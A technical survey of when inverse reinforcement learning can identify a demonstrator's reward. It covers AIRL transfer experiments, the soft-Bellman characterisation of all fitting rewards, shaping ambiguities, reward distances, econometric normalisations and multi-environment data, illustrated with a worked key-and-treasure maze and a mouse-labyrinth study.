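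Informally, when there are many states, each row of P spreads its probability over all of them, so multiplying a vector by P replaces each entry with roughly the vector's average. If that average is zero, P maps the vector to nearly zero, so P − I roughly flips its sign and hardly changes its length. The singular values are therefore close to 1. The exception is a constant vector, which P leaves unchanged and P − I maps to zero.

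Simulations with 900 and 2,500 states agreed with the theorem. Zhang and colleagues also simulated mazes with one or two barriers by setting some transition probabilities to zero. As the barriers widened, some singular values moved further from 1. The theory covers only limited barriers.

The theorem supports the claim that the rank condition usually holds, but only for unusual environments. Under its flat prior, the agent can jump from any state to any other in a single step, whereas an agent in a maze can only move to neighbouring positions. The condition often holds in ordinary environments too, since they commonly have one final trap or none. But the condition doesn't guarantee a unique reward, so the fact that it often holds is little evidence that AIRL recovers the right one.

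### Later tests of transfer

Several groups found that AIRL's rewards transferred less well than the 2017 results suggested. Zhang and colleagues list reports of poor transfer by Arnob (2020), Xu and colleagues (2022) and Hoshino and colleagues (2022). These groups had trained the policy with soft actor-critic (SAC) instead of the original method. SAC is more data-efficient because it reuses stored experience, and it gives the policy a bonus for randomising its actions.

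Both 2024 papers argue that this replacement caused the failures. They report tests of AIRL with SAC and with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which learns only from what the current policy has just done. In each test, a reward recovered in one environment was used to train a new agent in another. In three tests, the environments were point mazes with different walls. In the other two, the reward was recovered with the normal ant, and the new agent was an ant with disabled legs in one test and with legs twice as long in the other.

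The rewards that AIRL recovered with SAC transferred poorly. Those it recovered with PPO transferred well if SAC then trained the new agent, which performed nearly as well as an agent trained on the true reward in all five tests. Using PPO at both stages also worked well when the wall moved from one side to the other, as in the 2017 experiment. Performance stayed good when Zhang and colleagues tried rewards from six points late in training for each task, between 4 and 5 million steps for the maze and between 9 and 10 million for the ant.

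These experiments are good evidence that the choice of training algorithm matters, but the explanations are less convincing. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* attributes the failures to SAC's bonus for randomising, which adds a term that depends on log π to the recovered reward. Its derivation assumes a demonstrator who maximises reward alone. With a finite set of actions, such a demonstrator randomises only between equally good ones, and if it never randomises, the extra term is zero. If the demonstrator values randomness, as in Fu and colleagues' theory, the learner needs the bonus to model it correctly. The random-matrix paper instead attributes the failures to variance from reweighting old experience, but standard SAC doesn't reweight experience in this way.

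The tests also share a limitation with those of 2017, since they come from the same two families of tasks and measure how well a new agent performs. Neither task has anything like a key, which the agent must get before it can do anything else and might plausibly want for its own sake. A good score in five new environments also doesn't mean that the reward is right, because every reward in the end-state table with c up to 0.5 would do well in all the mazes considered so far.

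### Matching states without looking at actions

Ni and colleagues' f-IRL (2020) takes another approach to learning state-only rewards. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, the method compares the share of time that the learner and the demonstrator spend in each state. It measures the gap between these two distributions with an f-divergence, one of a family of measures of how much probability distributions differ. It then calculates how a small change in each reward parameter would change the gap, and adjusts the parameters to make the gap smaller. The learned reward is stationary, meaning that it doesn't depend on the learner's current policy. Xu and colleagues' receding-horizon IRL (2022) also learns a cost that depends on the state, and aims to cope with noise in both the demonstrations and the control of the system.

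Matching states needs no record of actions, which is useful if the observer only has video or position data. In the key maze, it also loses no information. A run without mistakes spends one step in each of N, K and D. The softmax demonstrator averages 1.027 steps in N, 1.018 in K and 1.011 in D, and how often it makes each mistake can be calculated from the excess. A learner that matches these averages with a state-only reward must therefore give N, K and D equal rewards, as AIRL does. The learner also faces the same ambiguity about the end state.

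### When actions have costs

All of this assumes that the true reward depends only on the state. Many real rewards also depend on the agent's actions, which may burn fuel or take effort. Suppose that fetching the key burns fuel worth 0.09 and that the treasure is still worth 1. Going for the treasure from N is then worth 0.729 − 0.09 = 0.639. Because this is lower than before, the demonstrator loses less by wasting a step, so it tries the locked door 4.1 per cent of the time instead of 2.6 per cent.

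A state-only learner has no way to charge for the act of fetching. It has to attribute the extra delay to something about being in N. If it keeps the treasure at 1, it reports a reward of 0.01 for every step without the key and 0 for every step in K and D. To check this, shape the true reward with a potential of −0.1 in N and 0 everywhere else:

fetch: −0.09 + 0.9 × 0 − (−0.1) = 0.01

try door: 0 + 0.9 × (−0.1) − (−0.1) = 0.01

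Both actions in N now have the same reward, so a state-only function can represent it, and the shaping doesn't change the demonstrator's behaviour. The penalty for burning fuel has been replaced by a small reward for not having a key.

The recovered reward fits perfectly in the original maze but does not transfer. Suppose the key has rusted to its hook, so each attempt to fetch it burns the same amount of fuel as before but succeeds only one time in ten. Under the true reward, trying until the key comes loose and then going for the treasure is worth −0.09, so the agent should leave the key alone and get 0. The recovered reward does not penalize the attempts. Under it, trying for the key is worth about 0.44 and staying without it only 0.1, so the agent keeps burning fuel until it gets the key.

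Sometimes no state-only reward fits even the original behaviour. Suppose the agent can fetch the key on foot with no penalty or by car with a penalty of 0.09, and both actions lead to K. At a temperature of 0.02, the demonstrator walks about 90 times as often as it drives. A state-only reward makes the two actions equally good, because they have the same start and end states. AIRL can at best give them the same score, so an agent trained on its reward would drive half the time. f-IRL cannot recover the preference either, since walking and driving produce the same sequence of states.

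This drawback may be visible in the 2017 benchmarks, where Fu and colleagues also compared how well the two versions of AIRL imitated the expert in their training environments. On a simulated running robot called Half-Cheetah, the version with a reward on states and actions scored 1839.8, slightly above the expert's 1811.2, while the state-only version scored 891.9. The gap was smaller for a simulated ant, where the state-only version scored 1089.3 and the other 1238.6, and almost zero for a swimming robot. The paper does not explain the gap. It could arise because the true reward penalizes effort, or because the learned reward function was too simple, since its reward term was linear in these continuous tasks.

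If g also depended on the action, the learner could represent the price of fuel. But setting g to the advantage and h to zero would then fit the log perfectly too, and the observer would need something else, such as demonstrations from several environments, to rule out that solution.

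## 2021 to 2026: the full set of rewards that explain one behaviour

The assumption that a demonstrator's reward depends only on the state fails when actions carry their own penalties. Without that assumption, an observer needs to know which rewards could explain the behaviour. In 2021, Cao and colleagues answered this for softmax demonstrators by describing every reward on states and actions that produces a given policy.

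### One reward for each choice of values

Their Theorem 1 concerns a demonstrator with temperature λ whose policy π gives every action a positive probability. Choose any function v that assigns a number to each state. Then exactly one reward f has π as its softmax policy and v as its soft value function:

f(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) v(s′)

This is the soft Bellman equation solved for the reward, so no other reward could work. It remains to prove that f does work for every v, because an agent with this reward has its own soft values, which might differ from v. Let g(s) be the difference between the agent's soft value and v(s), divided by λ. Substituting f into the soft Bellman equation gives

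exp g(s) = Σ π(a|s) exp(γ Σ P(s′|s,a) g(s′))

The right side is an average over actions, and each action's term depends on the average of g over the next states. If G is the largest value of g, the right side is therefore at most exp(γG). In the state where g equals G, this means that G ≤ γG, and since γ is below 1, G is at most zero. The same argument shows that the smallest value of g is at least zero. So g is zero everywhere, the agent's soft values are v, and its policy is π. (Cao and colleagues get the same two bounds from Jensen's inequality.)

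Counting unknowns gives the same result. With n states and k actions in each, the reward has nk numbers. The policy has only n(k − 1) independent probabilities, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. That leaves n free numbers in the reward, one per state. The key maze has seven action rewards and three independent probabilities, so four numbers stay free if the end state has a value of 0. More runs of the maze measure the three probabilities more precisely but give no information about the four free numbers.

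### Three rewards for the same doorway

Suppose that a demonstrator in the doorway enters 80 per cent of the time and waits 20 per cent of the time, with λ = 1 and γ = 0.9. The simplest choice is v = 0 everywhere, which makes the rewards log 0.8 = −0.223 for entering and log 0.2 = −1.609 for waiting. With v(D) = 2 and v(T) = 0, they are instead

enter: −0.223 + 2 − 0.9 × 0 = 1.777

wait: −1.609 + 2 − 0.9 × 2 = −1.409

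To check this, add the discounted value of the next state to each reward. The soft Q-values are 1.777 for entering and −1.409 + 1.8 = 0.391 for waiting. They differ by 1.386, which is log 4, so the demonstrator enters four times as often as it waits. A third choice of v makes both doorway rewards zero and puts all the reward on the treasure:

| Name | v(D) | v(T) | Enter | Wait | Collect the treasure |
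|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-policy reward | 0 | 0 | −0.223 | −1.609 | 0 |
| Entry reward | 2 | 0 | 1.777 | −1.409 | 0 |
| Treasure reward | 16.09 | 17.63 | 0 | 0 | 17.63 |

These three rewards describe a demonstrator that dislikes waiting, one that enjoys walking through doors, and one that wants treasure. All three demonstrators enter 80 per cent of the time.

The reward for fetching the key is log π(fetch|N) + v(N) − 0.9v(K), so an observer can also make that reward any number by choosing v(N).

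Any two choices of v give rewards that differ only by potential-based shaping averaged over the next states, as with IQ-Learn. So for a softmax demonstrator in a single environment, shaping accounts for all the ambiguity in rewards on states and actions.

### Continuous states and actions

Theorem 1 assumes finitely many states and actions, so it does not apply to most robots. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the identifiability results to very general state and action spaces, including continuous ones, for tasks with a fixed number of steps and bounded rewards. A probability density p over actions replaces the table of probabilities.

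They also show that the log-policy reward, which is now the temperature times log p, still has a soft value of zero everywhere. Fitting a policy directly to the recorded behaviour by maximum likelihood is therefore equivalent to IRL that searches only among log-policy rewards.

For rewards that are weighted sums of features, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a test of whether behaviour determines the weights. The test uses the Hessian of the IRL loss, a matrix that measures how sharply the fit worsens as the weights change. Two sets of weights produce the same behaviour exactly when the Hessian maps their difference to zero. Their formula for the Hessian implies that this happens when the difference between the two rewards never makes one action better than another, counting later effects. They also prove that the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n with n demonstrations,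 but the proof assumes that different weights always produce different behaviour.

### What each kind of data leaves open

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse and colleagues work out what several kinds of data, not only softmax behaviour, can determine when data are unlimited. Their rewards may depend on the next state as well as the state and action, which adds an ambiguity they call S′-redistribution. This is any change to the reward that keeps the average reward of each action the same. For example, if an action leads to two states equally often, the observer can add 5 to the reward for reaching one and subtract 5 from the reward for reaching the other. Rewards for impossible steps can take any value, since they never enter the average.

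| What the observer knows | What stays open with rewards on (s,a,s′) | What stays open with rewards on (s,a) |
|---|---|---|
| A Q-function | redistribution | nothing |
| A softmax policy | redistribution and shaping | shaping |
| All the best actions in every state | redistribution, shaping and the size of each mistake's loss | shaping and the size of each mistake's loss |

The Q-function row holds for the Q-values of any known policy, for optimal Q-values and for soft Q-values. An observer who knows the Q-values and the dynamics can subtract the expected discounted future value from each Q-value and recover the action's expected reward exactly. Such an observer who mistakes the Q-values for rewards therefore has the information needed to avoid the error.

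A perfect expert's policy leaves more open than shaping because it shows which actions are worse but not how much worse. Skalse and colleagues describe the set of fitting rewards as follows. Choose any value Ψ(s) for each state, then choose rewards so that

E[r(s,a,s′) + γΨ(s′)] = Ψ(s) for each best action

E[r(s,a,s′) + γΨ(s′)] < Ψ(s) for every other action

where E is the average over next states. In the key maze with Ψ = 0, each correct action has a reward of 0 and each mistake can have any negative reward. Shaping would keep the losses from the three mistakes at 0.0729, 0.081 and 0.09. A perfect expert's policy is also consistent with losses of 5, 0.001 and 300.

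Not every reward that favours the expert's actions is in this set. Cao and colleagues suggest that an observer of a perfect expert could give any positive reward to the best action in each state and zero to the others. This works if the positive rewards are equal but can fail otherwise. In the returning-key maze, a reward of 100 for fetching the key and 1 for each later correct step makes it best to fetch the key and put it back over and over.

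Skalse and colleagues distinguish a policy from the trajectories it produces. A softmax demonstrator eventually tries every action in every state it can reach, so its trajectories leave only the rewards of unreachable steps undetermined. A perfect expert, however, never visits some reachable states. If the expert always ignored a side room in the maze, the rewards in that room could be almost anything, as long as the reward for stepping into it was low enough to keep the expert out.

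The catalogue also covers people's comparisons of short pieces of behaviour. If a person judges each piece by its total reward and makes mistakes at a rate that depends on the difference in total reward, unlimited comparisons determine the reward of every possible step. For example, the person can compare "fetches the key" with an empty piece of behaviour, and would choose each half the time if fetching the key had no reward of its own. Comparisons of whole episodes are less informative because they leave open any shaping whose potential is the same in every starting state.

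### Testing whether an ambiguity matters

An observer doesn't always need to know the exact reward. Skalse and colleagues therefore compare what the data leave open with what the intended use can tolerate. Let f(R) be the data that a reward R would produce, and let g(R) be the result that the observer wants to compute from it. The data are sufficient if, for every pair of rewards,

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

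In words, whenever two rewards produce the same data, they must also give the same answer to the observer's question.

The test implies that data can't contain more information about the reward than the data they are derived from. For example, soft Q-values determine a softmax policy, so if the Q-values are too ambiguous for some use, the policy and any demonstrations drawn from it are too.

When the observer wants a plan for the same environment, g(R) is the set of best policies. Shaping and redistribution don't change that set, so a softmax demonstrator's policy passes the test. A perfect expert's policy also passes, provided the expert takes each best action some of the time. The observer then knows that any action the expert never takes is worse, which rules out the all-zero reward that Ng and Russell's condition allowed.

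Skalse and colleagues warn that real learning algorithms may not find the best policy, so it may be safer to preserve the ranking of all policies, not just the best one. Shaping preserves that ranking, but changing the sizes of the losses can reorder imperfect policies. An observer with an imperfect planner therefore has a reason to prefer a softmax demonstrator to a perfect one.

### New dynamics

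Planning for a changed environment is much less tolerant. Suppose that the two actions in the doorway swap destinations, so that "wait" leads to the treasure and "enter" leaves the agent in the doorway. Softmax agents that plan with the three doorway rewards now behave quite differently:

| Reward | How often the agent chooses "wait", which now leads to the treasure |
|---|---|
| Log-policy reward | 20% |
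| Entry reward | almost never |
| Treasure reward | 80% |

The log-policy and entry rewards both fitted the original behaviour perfectly. The log-policy agent copies the old probabilities, while the entry agent stays in place and collects 1.777 at every step.

Skalse and colleagues prove a more drastic result in Theorem 4.2 for rewards that depend on the next state. For any true reward and any old and new dynamics, some redistributed version of the true reward fits the old environment just as well but has any average rewards we choose in the new one, for every state and action whose dynamics have changed. Even an observer who knew the old Q-values exactly could not rule out this redistributed reward.

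Suppose the lock in the key maze sticks, so that "open" succeeds half the time. Adding m to the reward for success and subtracting m from the reward for failure leaves the average reward unchanged. If someone oils the lock and "open" succeeds 60 per cent of the time, the added reward averages 0.6m − 0.4m = 0.2m. With m = 5 this is 1, as much as the treasure, and m can be chosen to give any other number. The argument is even simpler when the old dynamics are deterministic, because the log contains no evidence about the new step.

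The theorem is about guarantees. An observer who preferred small rewards would have no reason to choose m = 5 and might do well in the new maze, but that success would depend on the preference rather than the demonstrations.

The result also requires a reward that depends on the next state. If the reward depends only on the state and action, redistribution isn't possible and m disappears. Cao and colleagues point out that this simplification loses nothing in a fixed environment, since one can replace r(s,a,s′) with its average over next states. It does lose information when the dynamics change. If the agent gets 1 whenever the sticking door opens, the average reward for trying is 0.5. The average should rise to 0.6 after someone oils the lock, but a table over states and actions keeps it at 0.5. Such a table also leaves the shaping ambiguity, which was enough to produce the three different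 agents in the doorway.

### What the labyrinth mice wanted

Reading the reward as a motive allows the least ambiguity of any use, because the observer wants the reward itself. Skalse and Abate (2024) write mainly with this use in mind in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Knowing a softmax policy is not enough for this use, because it leaves one number per state undetermined.

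Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, studied recordings of mice that Rosenberg and colleagues had let loose in a dark labyrinth for seven hours. The labyrinth had 127 nodes, and at each one a mouse could stay, reverse, or turn left or right where there was a passage. Ten of the mice were thirsty and could drink from a port at the end of one branch. Ten others were not thirsty and had no water port.

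Ashwood and colleagues assumed that a mouse's goals drift over time. Their reward is a weighted sum of a few "goal maps", each of which gives every node a fixed reward, and the weights change gradually during a trip. At each moment the reward depends only on the node, and the model mouse follows a softmax policy, planning as if that reward would last forever. For each group, the researchers selected about 200 similar trips, fitted the maps and weights to 80 per cent of them and tested the predictions on the rest.

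For the thirsty mice they recovered a "water" map, with a large reward at the water port and small rewards elsewhere, and a "home" map, with a large reward at the entrance. Water had the higher reward at the start of a trip, and home overtook it after about six seconds. For the other mice they recovered a home map and an "explore" map, which had rewards at many nodes, a very low reward at home and its highest reward at a node close to home. They interpreted the explore map as a wish to leave home and venture into the maze. The model predicted held-out trips much better than two IRL methods with fixed rewards.

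The water map seems to separate ends from means correctly, because it gives little reward to the several junctions a mouse has to pass to reach the water. The experimenters also had independent evidence for this, since they had made the mice thirsty and knew where the water was.

The explore map has no such support. It could show that mice like the node near home, or only that the node is on the way to places they want to reach. Ashwood and colleagues write that they can recover the rewards at each timestep only up to an additive constant. If that were the only ambiguity, the design could distinguish these explanations. Fu and colleagues' linked-states theorem supports Ashwood and colleagues' claim for a mouse that follows a softmax policy, with a state-only reward and a known discount factor, because a mouse can stay at any node or move to a neighbour. But real mice may not meet these conditions.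 If the effort of running or turning reduces a mouse's reward, the reward depends on the action, and a node's recovered reward may include part of that reduction.

An incorrect discount factor causes a more specific problem. Suppose that the true discount factor is γ, the true reward depends only on the state, and V is its soft value function. An observer who assumes γ′ instead can choose v = (γ/γ′)V in Theorem 1. The discounted future term is then the same as before, because γ′ × (γ/γ′) = γ, and the recovered reward at temperature 1 is

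r(s) + (γ/γ′ − 1) V(s)

This still depends only on the state and fits the behaviour perfectly. If γ′ is too low, the observer has added a multiple of the value to the reward. In the key maze with a treasure of 50 and γ = 0.9, an observer who assumes γ′ = 0.5 can recover these rewards:

| State | True reward | Soft value | Recovered reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| N (no key) | 0 | 36.5 | 29.2 |
| K (key in hand) | 0 | 40.5 | 32.4 |
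| D (doorway) | 0 | 45.0 | 36.0 |
| T (treasure room) | 50 | 50 | 90.0 |

Holding the key now appears to be worth 3.2 more per step than not holding it. The state-only restriction kept the key's value out of the recovered reward in the previous section, but it does so only if the observer has the right discount factor.

Ashwood and colleagues chose the discount factor that best predicted held-out trips. With an unrestricted state-only reward, every discount factor between 0 and 1 would predict equally well. In their model, only the small number of maps and the bias towards small rewards and slowly changing weights could make one discount factor predict better than another, and none of these is evidence about how far ahead a mouse looks. A single discount factor also may not describe an animal. Skalse and Abate cite extensive behavioural research in which hyperbolic discounting fits people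 better than the exponential discounting that IRL usually assumes.

A discount factor that is too low could produce a peak like the one in the explore map, because many parts of the labyrinth are easy to reach from a node near the entrance. The peak could also appear because the mice liked the node itself. All the mice in each group explored the same layout, so the study can't distinguish these explanations. A second layout in which that node was a dead end would have helped to distinguish them.

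Ashwood and colleagues checked that their method could recover known goal maps from simulated trips. But the simulated agents had state-only rewards and followed the assumed softmax policy exactly, so the test couldn't show what the method recovers when neither is true of a real animal. The distinction between reward and value matters for the follow-up work they suggest. Researchers who compare the recovered rewards with brain activity could mistake a signal of value for one of reward. Engineers who use the maps to make artificial agents explore would be planning with them in a new setting, where ambiguities that were harmless in the labyrinth can change behaviour.

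### Distances that ignore shaping

Researchers who know the true reward, as in a simulation, can measure how far a recovered reward is from it, but comparing the numbers directly can be misleading. In the earlier key maze example, a crude potential gave a shaped reward of 0.9 for fetching the key and 0 for collecting the treasure. The distance between this reward and the true one, calculated as the square root of the summed squared differences, is 1.36. The all-zero reward is only 1 away, although it gives the agent no reason to do anything.

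Gleave and colleagues addressed this in 2021 with a distance called EPIC. Jenner and colleagues explain that EPIC converts each reward to a standard form shared by all its shaped versions, then measures the distance between the standard forms. The STARC distances that Skalse and Abate use also ignore shaping.

Jenner and colleagues' own standard form is the smallest reward in each set of shaped versions, as measured by the weighted sum of its squares. They prove that there is exactly one. Here it is for the key maze, with equal weights and a potential of 0 in the end state:

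| State and action | True reward | Shaped reward that pays for the key | Standard form of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| N, fetch | 0 | 0.9 | 0.007 |
| N, try door | 0 | 0 | −0.068 |
| K, open | 0 | −0.1 | 0.014 |
| K, wait | 0 | −0.1 | −0.076 |
| D, enter | 0 | −0.1 | 0.021 |
| D, wait | 0 | −0.1 | −0.086 |
| T, collect | 1 | 0 | 0.019 |

Both rewards have the same standard form, so the distance between them is zero. The standard form is close to the table of advantages, with small numbers for correct actions and larger penalties for mistakes. It is useful for comparing rewards but a poor description of what the agent wants.

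A distance of zero is correct for someone planning in the original maze, because both rewards rank all policies there in the same order. It is also correct for a changed maze if the recovered reward includes the intact shaping term for every newly possible step.

That verdict is wrong if the observer keeps the reward as a table over states and actions and then changes the dynamics, as in the returning-key maze. The table is not a shaped version of the true reward in that maze, so the comparison would detect the problem if it included the new step from K back to N. Jenner and colleagues criticise EPIC for evaluating rewards on steps known to be impossible, which can make distances unreasonably large. The criticism is fair in a fixed environment, and their own standard form uses only possible steps. But an observer who expects the dynamics to change should include steps that may become possible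 later.

A distance of zero is also the wrong result for someone who wants to know the agent's motive. An IRL method could get a perfect score in every test even if its recovered reward implied that the agent wants the key and is indifferent to the treasure. The direct distance of 1.36 is more informative here because it reflects both mistakes.

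## From econometrics to 2026: assumptions and data that narrow the set

A softmax demonstrator's behaviour is consistent with any value v(s) in each state, and each choice of v gives a different reward. Economists who study dynamic discrete choice met this ambiguity early, and they usually resolve it by assuming they know the reward of one action in each state. John Rust's 1987 model of a maintenance manager deciding when to replace bus engines has such a reference action. According to Kang, Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved in 2002 that behaviour determines rewards only up to shaping, and that knowing one reward per state removes the ambiguity. Cao and colleagues proved the first result for IRL 19 years later.

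### One known action in every state

The reference action is often doing nothing or leaving the market, and the modeller typically gives it a reward of 0. Kang's proof that this fixes all the other rewards has three steps, written here for a demonstrator with temperature λ.

1. The log probabilities of two actions in a state differ by the difference in their soft Q-values, divided by λ. Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller used this relation in 1993 to estimate models without solving the decision problem over and over.
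2. The reference action has no reward, so its Q-value is just the discounted value of the next state. Its Q-value is also V(s) + λ log π(ref|s). Setting these equal gives

V(s) = −λ log π(ref|s) + γ Σ P(s′|s,ref) V(s′)

3. This equation has exactly one solution when γ is below 1. Once V is known, subtracting the discounted future value from each Q-value gives the rewards.

In the key maze, suppose the treasure is worth 1, the temperature is 0.02, and the reference actions are trying the locked door in N and waiting in K and D. All three actions leave the agent where it is, so the equation reduces to V(s) = −0.02 log π(ref|s)/(1 − 0.9). Their log probabilities were −3.650, −4.053 and −4.501, which gives values of 0.730, 0.811 and 0.900. The demonstrator wastes a step less often in more valuable states.

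The treasure room is a problem because its only action is collecting the treasure. That action has to be the reference, so the observer must know its reward in advance. An observer who follows convention and sets that reward to 0 infers that the demonstrator gets 0.9 for walking through the door.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) brings a broader family of such assumptions, called normalisations, into IRL. The observer picks a reference policy μ, which may mix several actions, and states what its average reward g(s) is in each state. A single reference action is the special case in which μ always takes that action. Another option is to let μ take every action equally often and set g to 0, so that the rewards in each state add up to zero. These three sets of assumptions give quite different rewards in the maze:

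| Assumption | Fetch | Open | Enter | Collect | Three mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes have reward 0, treasure has reward 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Mistakes and treasure have reward 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Rewards in each state add up to 0 | 0.055 | 0.067 | 0.082 | 0 | −0.055, −0.067, −0.082 |

The last row rewards every means and gives nothing for the end. All three rewards fit the log perfectly, so checking the fit can't reveal a wrong reference. Kang calls the reference action a normalisation rather than a restriction, because it doesn't limit which preferences the model can represent. That is right if the observer only wants to describe behaviour in one environment. But an observer who predicts behaviour in another environment, or interprets the reward as a motive, is making a factual claim about what the demonstrator gets from the reference action.

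### Predictions that survive a wrong reference

Economists want these models to predict the effects of new policies, as in Rawat and Rust's example of the Danish car tax, so it matters which predictions depend on the reference. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) proves that the difference in value between two policies doesn't depend on the reference, as long as the dynamics and the discount factor stay the same. This is because every reward that fits is a shaped version of every other, and shaping shifts the value of all policies by the same amount. To compare policies, an observer can therefore use log π as the reward and skip the normalisation.

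The same argument covers a demonstrator who loses some of its options. Take the noisier demonstrator from earlier, with a treasure worth 1 and a temperature of 1. It enters from the doorway 22 per cent of the time and opens the door from K 29 per cent of the time. If waiting in the doorway becomes impossible, it opens the door only 21 per cent of the time, because the doorway no longer offers the bonus for randomising. An observer who plans with log π, which gives nothing for the treasure, also predicts 21 per cent. Charging the demonstrator a known amount for an action is safe too, since adding the same charge to two shaped versions leaves them shaped versions of each other. (The observer must know how large the charge is relative to the temperature.)

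Predictions for new dynamics or a new discount factor generally depend on the reference. Suppose that waiting with the key has a true reward of −0.01 per step, perhaps because the key is heavy, but the observer assumes a reward of 0. Waiting leads back to K, so the error recurs at every step and the observer overestimates V(K) by 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.1. The observer then subtracts too much future value when inferring the reward for fetching the key, and infers −0.09. For opening the door, the observer infers a reward of 0.1. With γ = 0.99, the error in V(K) would be 1, which equals the reward for the treasure.

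The factor 1/(1 − γ) is the worst case. If the reference action in K were opening the door, an error of 0.01 would make V(K) wrong by only 0.01, because the agent moves on to a state where the reference is correct. In a process that never ends, the same error in every state adds a constant to all rewards, which is harmless.

A small error can still ruin a plan. Suppose the true reward for waiting with the key is 0.02 and the observer assumes 0. V(K) is then too low by 0.2, so the recovered reward is 0.18 for fetching the key and −0.2 for opening the door. This does no harm in the open-door maze, because every step into or out of K leads where it did before. But in the returning-key maze, the agent again fetches the key and puts it back forever. Under the recovered reward, this loop is worth about 0.95 and going for the treasure only 0.729, but under the true reward the loop is worth about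 0.09.

Van der Laan and colleagues also show how to construct valid confidence intervals for quantities such as a policy's value, even when flexible machine-learning methods estimate the demonstrator's choices and the dynamics. One of their examples is the value of an agent that plans with log π in a new environment. With the original temperature and actions, that agent copies the old policy, so we can't infer what the demonstrator would do there from even a narrow, correct interval.

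### Estimating a reward from a reference

The 2025 method, called GenPQR, estimates log π with any classifier and then solves a Bellman equation for an agent that follows μ and receives log π − g as its reward. If Q is the Q-value for that agent, the recovered reward at temperature 1 is

r(s,a) = g(s) + Q(s,a) − Σ μ(b|s) Q(s,b), summing over the actions b

This is the reference policy's advantage plus the average reward the observer assumed. It is a legitimate reward because the observer supplied g, whereas the demonstrator's own advantage would follow from the log alone.

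*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* compares GenPQR with DeepPQR, a 2020 method by Geng and colleagues that relies on a single reference action. DeepPQR learns the reference value only from steps on which the demonstrator took that action, while GenPQR learns from all steps. The test is a simulated task in which the reference action's true reward is zero. With 200 trajectories and a rare reference action, the mean squared error was 2.60 for DeepPQR and 0.91 for GenPQR. With 2,500 trajectories and a more common reference action, the errors were 0.70 and 0.60. When the number of actions rose from 5 to 40, the reference action appeared about 800 times instead of 6,400, and DeepPQR's error rose above 4 while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5.

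These results test how accurately each method estimates the reward when the reference is right, not when it is wrong. Even with the right reference, the factor 1/(1 − γ) magnifies sampling error. In 1,000 runs of the maze, the demonstrator waits with the key about 18 times, so the estimate of V(K) has a standard error of about 0.05 when the treasure is worth 1.

Another experiment is more promising because it measures g instead of assuming it. Suppose one data set records doctors' treatment decisions, and a second records patients' conditions and outcomes under standard care but not their treatments. The second data set gives the average reward in each state, which is enough to determine the rest of the reward function. In a simulation with 20 actions, adding 5,000 trajectories of outcome data cut GenPQR's error from 0.443 to 0.210, while DeepPQR's error was 2.253. Adding only 100 made no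 clear difference. In the key maze, outcome data would show an average reward of 0 in N, K and D and 1 in T, and the observer would recover the true reward. This method works only if the recorded outcome is what the demonstrator cares about.

### Watching the demonstrator in another maze

Data from a second environment can replace some of these assumptions. If the demonstrator has the same reward in both environments, the observer can discard every reward that fits its behavior in only one.

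The original maze leaves four potentials free, Φ(N), Φ(K), Φ(D) and Φ(T), with the end state's potential held at 0. Each choice gives a table of rewards r(s,a) + 0.9Φ(s′) − Φ(s). Now add softmax demonstrations from the open-door maze, which come with potentials of their own, written Φ′. Both must produce the same table. Collecting the treasure leads to the end in both mazes, so Φ′(T) = Φ(T). Waiting in K and D leads nowhere in both, so Φ′ = Φ there too. Fetching leads from N to K in both, which gives Φ′(N) = Φ(N). The only action left is trying the door, which leads to N in one maze and D in the other:

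0.9Φ(N) − Φ(N) = 0.9Φ(D) − Φ(N), so Φ(N) = Φ(D)

The demonstrator tries the locked door 2.6 per cent of the time and walks through the open one 98.3 per cent of the time. The size of that increase depends on how much better the doorway is than standing outside, so the observer can infer from it that V(D) − V(N) is 0.170. This rules out the normalisation in which each state's rewards add up to zero, because there V(D) − V(N) is −0.100.

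The demonstrations add no information about V(K), even though the demonstrator is plainly ignoring the key. A reward of 0.9 for fetching the key, −0.1 for each step of waiting with it and −1 for using it to open the door fits both mazes. Someone with this reward gains nothing by picking up the key, because they must later take the penalty for using it.

The returning-key maze supplies the missing comparison. Here the actions in N, D and T lead where they always did, so the two sets of potentials agree again. Waiting in K now leads to N:

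0.9Φ(K) − Φ(K) = 0.9Φ(N) − Φ(K), so Φ(K) = Φ(N)

A new maze therefore helps only where it changes an action's outcome. Two more variants resolve the remaining ambiguity. In one, the doorway slopes, so an agent that waits there slides into the treasure room. In the other, trying the door in N ends the episode.

| Demonstrations added | Changed step | Equation gained | Potentials still free |
|---|---|---|---|
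| Original maze only | – | – | 4 |
| Open door | try door: N to D | Φ(N) = Φ(D) | 3 |
| Returning key | wait: K to N | Φ(K) = Φ(N) | 2 |
| Sloping doorway | wait: D to T | Φ(D) = Φ(T) | 1 |
| Trying the door ends the episode | try door: N to end | Φ(N) = 0 | 0 |

After the first three mazes, the observer knows that the key is only a means but still can't tell whether the agent values the treasure or walking through the door. A reward of 0.9 for entering and 0 for collecting fits all three mazes. The derivation also assumes that rewards can't depend on the next state. If they can, the open-door maze no longer requires Φ(N) = Φ(D).

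Some of this information takes many runs to collect. The demonstrator returns the key only about once in 2,000 visits to K, so 1,000 runs would probably contain no returns. Seeing no returns would still show that K is worth more than N, but not exactly how much more.

Cao and colleagues give the general condition for two environments. Write w and w′ for two functions of the state, one for each environment, and suppose that

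w(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) w(s′) = w′(s) − γ′ Σ P′(s′|s,a) w′(s′), for every state and action

If this can hold only when w or w′ is constant, the pair of environments is "value-distinguishing", and the two softmax policies determine the reward up to a constant. The condition gives one equation per state and action, with two unknowns per state. The key maze's seven actions give seven equations in eight unknowns, so no single extra environment can determine its reward up to a constant.

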